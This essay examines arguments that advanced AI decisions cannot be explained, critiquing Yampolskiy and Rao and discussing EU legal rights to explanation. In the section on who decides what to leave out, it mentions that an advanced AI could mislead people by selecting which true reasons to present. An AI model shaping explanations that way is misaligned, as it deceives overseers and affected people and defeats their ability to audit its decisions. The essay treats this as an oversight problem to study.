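Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about systems far more capable than any person that work in new and unrestricted fields. He accepts that people can fully explain simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. His definitions are as follows:

- *Unexplainability* means that, for certain decisions, nobody can give an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible".
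- *Incomprehensibility* means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate.

The claims are nearly the same, because if no human can understand any accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible to people.

Both definitions concern "certain decisions", so a single incomprehensible decision would be enough to satisfy them. In his conclusion, Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. One of his own examples counts against this. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the proof is a single line of play that a club player can follow. With three replies at each of the 11 turns before checkmate,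 there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines to check. How hard the proof is to follow depends on the position, and a much stronger program could give the same proof.

### A loan decision with 100 inputs

In Yampolskiy's main example, a bank's neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a loan. To explain the decision exactly, the bank would have to list all the facts and the network's weights, which would tell the applicant very little. If the bank names only the one or two most important facts, it leaves out at least 98 others that also contributed. A network that used only the top two might have decided differently.

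This argument equates incomplete explanations with inaccurate ones. A bank that tells a loan applicant "Your recent default counted most against you" can be telling the truth without listing every factor. The explanation becomes inaccurate only if the bank implies that nothing else mattered.

A short explanation can also identify facts that were enough to guarantee the result. Suppose the network adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. The applicant gets −60 for a recent default and −25 for a low income. If each of the other 98 facts can add at most half a point, together they can add at most 49. The total cannot rise above −36, so the default and the low income guarantee a refusal. If each of the other facts could add a whole point, the total could reach 13, and those two facts would not be enough.

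Whether a short and accurate explanation exists therefore depends on the decision. Real networks do more than add points, and the theorems on sufficient reasons showed that finding a guarantee of this kind can take an enormous search. The loan example is more convincing for verdicts like the one based on a thousand weak facts, where naming only a few would be misleading.

### Counting and compression

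Yampolskiy also treats explanation as a form of compression. He argues that a useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision. A string of binary digits can represent any combination of model and data. There are eight strings of three digits but only seven shorter ones (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string), so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same code.

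The same is true at every length, and most strings hardly compress at all. Any method can shorten fewer than one string in a thousand by more than ten digits. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the complete model.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the decisions people care about are incompressible. A network that predicts well for patients it has never seen must have picked up regularities, and regularities make data easier to compress. The argument is more convincing for a store of unrelated facts, such as the birthdays and prescriptions of a million patients. No formula generates these facts, so a complete description has to be about as long as the store itself.

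Even then, a single decision rarely depends on the whole store. If the hospital's ten million facts were incompressible, the ibuprofen verdict would still have a support set of five. The counting argument relies on encoding the whole model, so that explaining one decision means reproducing everything the system could ever do. An incompressible string can also be short enough for anyone to read, as a random four-digit PIN is.

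Yampolskiy considers restricting an AI to decisions it can explain. He objects that these would not always be the best decisions, and that choosing worse ones could be unsafe. If two treatments work equally well, a hospital loses nothing when its program recommends the one whose reasons a doctor can check. But the patient could die under this restriction if the only treatment that would save them is one the program can't explain.

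### Weaker machines and smaller memories

Yampolskiy compares people and superintelligence to a weaker and a stronger type of abstract machine. Computer scientists rank these machines by the sets of strings they can recognise. The weakest, the finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot always tell whether a string is some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, because it has too few states to count a long run of *a*s. Stronger machines can do this but fail at harder tasks.

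The theorem about *a*s and *b*s holds only because the strings can be of any length. If no string has more than a million letters, a finite automaton with enough states can handle them all. He admits that a real AI system also has finite memory, and that people would belong to the same class of machine if they had infinite time. The remaining argument is about practical limits on speed and memory.

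He contrasts human working memory, which holds about seven items, with a machine's memory of a trillion. Pen and paper make up for much of the difference in storage, but reading a trillion items at a minute each would take one person more than eight million working years. Notes also help less when many items affect each other, as in the experiments with interacting variables. These practical limits support his position better than automata theory does. If thousands of variables interacted in a decision and nobody could divide it into simpler parts, it might well be too complex for any human to understand. Nobody has shown how common such decisions would be.

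He also argues that because a human mind has a finite number of states, it can never fully understand a mind with many more. But a row of 300 light switches has more than 10⁹⁰ possible settings, and anyone can understand the one short rule that covers them all, which is that each switch controls the lamp above it. If the lamps depended on the switches in some arbitrary way, there would be no such rule.

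Yampolskiy also suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores compare people with each other and do not measure how difficult an idea is. His example of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from is more persuasive. The child gets a simplified answer because the full one would make no sense yet. Unlike the child, who can learn the rest later, an adult might never catch up with a superintelligence.

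### Gödel's theorem and self-understanding

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Every such system has some true statements about whole numbers that cannot be proved within it. Yampolskiy compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

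This argument doesn't apply to how a system reached its decision. If the drug program runs and outputs "unsafe", a record of the run proves that it gave that output, so the statement that it did is not one of Gödel's unprovable statements.

The theorem could matter when someone asks whether a decision was right. A system might act on a mathematical conjecture that is true but has no proof from the usual axioms. The system would have no such proof either, so an accurate explanation would describe the evidence that made the conjecture seem likely. The theorem applies to both simple and complex reasoners, so it doesn't show that a difference in complexity prevents explanation. Yampolskiy himself says his translation may not preserve what a decision was about.

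Yampolskiy also cites a comprehensibility theorem by Charlesworth, who was investigating whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Charlesworth says the theorem implies that no agent, human or artificial, can comprehend itself in a rigorous and deductive way. Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself.

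MYCIN is a counterexample to that inference. It had no understanding of itself, yet it correctly displayed the rules behind its questions. An overseer's task also differs from the one in the quoted passage, because the overseer is outside the system and may want to know about only one decision.

### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) states the idea more precisely. It defines an AI system as a function *f* that gives an output for every possible input, and an explanation as another function, *g*, that approximates *f* and that people find interpretable. It measures the simplicity of *g* by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*g*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *g* for every input. An explanation counts as interpretable if *K*(*g*) is at most *k*, a threshold representing how much a person can grasp.

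According to the complexity gap theorem, if *K*(*g*) is less than *K*(*f*), there is at least one input for which *g* and *f* give different outputs. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that *g* is simpler than *f* but gives the same output for every input.
2. Then *f* and *g* are the same function, so the shortest program for *g* also computes *f*.
3. It follows that *K*(*f*) is no greater than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

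Rao includes a small margin that depends on the programming language, but the proof doesn't need it.

The theorem is true, but it guarantees only that a simpler explanation will make at least one mistake. Suppose a model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient, which gives 1,048,576 possible combinations, and follows a simple rule for all but one of them. An explanation that omits the exception is wrong only for that combination. It fails completely if a regulator judges explanations by their worst mistake, but its average error over all the combinations is negligible.

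Rao uses the theorem to argue that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error all at once. That conclusion requires the unavoidable error to be large enough to matter, which the theorem doesn't establish.

He uses random functions, which have no pattern, to argue that the error can be large. He claims that an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false as stated, because an explanation could list the answers for three-quarters of the inputs and give the more common answer for the rest, making it wrong for at most an eighth of all inputs. His calculation works for explanations up to about 18% as long as the table. Random functions are hard to simplify, but a model that works well on new cases isn't random.

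Rao also argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. His method divides the inputs into small cells and records one output for each. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 cells, and the loan decision's hundred inputs would need 10¹⁰⁰. Some smooth functions may be that hard to describe, but many are much easier. If the loan network just adds up its weighted inputs, a list of the hundred weights describes it exactly. Rao also points out that real data often vary in far fewer ways than there are inputs, which makes shorter explanations possible.

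### Explanations that hold only nearby

An explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for cases similar to the one in question. Rao assumes that the model's output changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between inputs. Within a distance *r* of a given case, the output can then differ from that case's output by at most *Lr*. If *Lr* is no greater than the acceptable error *δ*, a single number is a good enough explanation for the whole region.

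For example, suppose a model puts Mrs Lund's risk of bleeding at 8%, and its estimate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for each year of age. For otherwise identical patients up to five years older or younger, "about 8%" is within one percentage point of the model's estimate. This is true however complicated the model is for other patients.

Rao claims that local explanations stay short in larger regions too, growing only with the logarithm of *Lr*/*δ*. He describes a program that divides the region into small pieces and returns the right value for each, but his proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those values, so a large region might need an explanation nearly as long as one for the whole model.

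"About 8%" also explains little, since it doesn't mention warfarin. If the region contains only Mrs Lund, the word "unsafe" reproduces the program's verdict perfectly. The complexity gap theorem therefore sets no useful limit on explanations of a single decision. A doctor who asks why ibuprofen is unsafe wants the facts and steps behind the verdict, and there may be only a few of these even if the model is very complex.

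### Are shorter programs easier to understand?

There are simple counterexamples to Rao's claim that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, corresponds to the minimum mental effort needed to understand that function. A one-line program can take a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 in ten steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A person can apply the rule easily and still have no idea how long the sequence will take or how high it will climb. By contrast, a list of ten thousand patients' allergies needs a long program, but a nurse can look up and understand any entry.

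People often make an explanation easier to follow by making it longer, for instance by adding examples and intermediate steps, or by spelling out conditions as in the alien experiments. The complexity gap theorem applies only to explanations simpler than the model, so it doesn't rule out a longer one that is fully accurate and easier to follow. Yampolskiy quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado's similar point that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information but not how hard it is to understand.

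A regulator could not use Kolmogorov complexity to test whether a particular system was too complex for people, because no general procedure can calculate it.

### Following every step

Every decision a computer makes takes a finite number of steps, so a complete and accurate record of those steps can exist, and a person can understand each step. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person checking one of these operations per second would need about 1,900 working years to finish.

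The record would be an accurate explanation made of comprehensible parts, but it would not help anyone understand the whole, for the same reasons as with unsurveyable proofs. Yampolskiy similarly thinks that converting a neural network into a huge decision tree would make it readable but not understandable.

His definition of incomprehensibility is also about what one human can completely understand, and overseers seldom work alone. Probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but a team of investigators can often explain a crash by dividing up the work, keeping notes and running tests, though it may take years. Dividing up the work is less effective when every part affects every other, as with modules of rules that share facts.

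### Simplifications that aren't strictly true

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues instead, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), that a simplified model of an AI system can give people real understanding even though it misrepresents the system, as idealised models do in science. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the space that gas molecules take up and the attraction between them, but it still explains why the pressure in a sealed tin rises by about a tenth when someone heats it from 27 °C to 57 °C. Physicists can use the law safely because they know when it fails, such as when the gas is close to condensing.

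Explanations of AI decisions need similar limits. "Warfarin raises her risk of bleeding, and ibuprofen would raise it further" leaves out Mrs Lund's dose. The omission is harmless if the program would rate ibuprofen unsafe at any dose she might take, but misleading if a slightly lower dose would change the rating. A pharmacist can find out which is true by changing the dose in a test copy of her record. The explanation fails under Yampolskiy's standard of 100% accuracy in both cases, but an auditor needs to tell them apart.

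### Who decides what to leave out?

Whoever chooses the simplification can use it to mislead. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor its explanations to exploit a particular person's mental limits. It could do so without lying, by selecting which reasons to give. For example, a bank whose decision draws on a hundred inputs could present any of 4,950 pairs as its main reasons.

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone with a low income and also everyone from certain postcodes. An applicant who meets both conditions receives a letter that mentions only her income. The letter is accurate, because her low income was enough for a refusal. An auditor who changed only her postcode would get the same result and miss the discrimination. To find it, the auditor would need to test applicants with good incomes from those postcodes.

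Overseers therefore need to choose some of the questions themselves and test the system on cases its owner did not select. They can also ask someone with an opposing interest for an explanation, as in debate. Yampolskiy is sceptical of that approach and surprised that researchers propose exposing people to competing explanations from AI systems. His worry is reasonable, but a person who hears only one explanation may have even less chance of noticing what it leaves out.

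### The legal right to an explanation

European law also has to specify how much an explanation should contain. The main judgment is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information it gave her contradicted the actual assessment by suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

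An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should give CK her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check what the company told her.

The Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might explain that CK would have passed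 with an extra €200 of monthly income.

The ruling almost reverses Yampolskiy's standard. He treats a selective explanation as a failure because it is incomplete. Under the ruling, a selective explanation can be enough if it reflects what the company actually did, and even a complete description fails if the person can't understand it. The right exists so that people can give their point of view and contest a decision. To do that, CK needs to know which facts to dispute, and that is far less than everything the model could do. Rao may be right that no regulation can guarantee "full explainability" for every system, but this judgment doesn't require it.

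Like the postcode test, the suggested form of explanation can miss one reason for a refusal when another was also enough. CK could not tell from a short explanation whether it was true. The judgment deals with part of this problem by requiring a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The GDPR also lets authorities demand any information they need for their work, so an authority with enough time and expertise could compare the short explanation with what the system did.

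The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As in the GDPR case, the law does not require a complete account.

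It is less clear when people can use this right. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force six days before that date and postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those that assess credit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, the list Article 86 refers to.

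The new date may not cover Article 86. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the earlier proposal as delaying Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final law has the same scope, the right formally began on 2 August 2026. It would probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III.

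Neither right clearly covers Mrs Lund. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but her doctor considers the program's verdict before deciding. Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and EU law generally treats software that advises on a patient's drugs as a medical device, which comes under a different annex. She could still ask her doctor, who would know only what the program had shown of its reasons.
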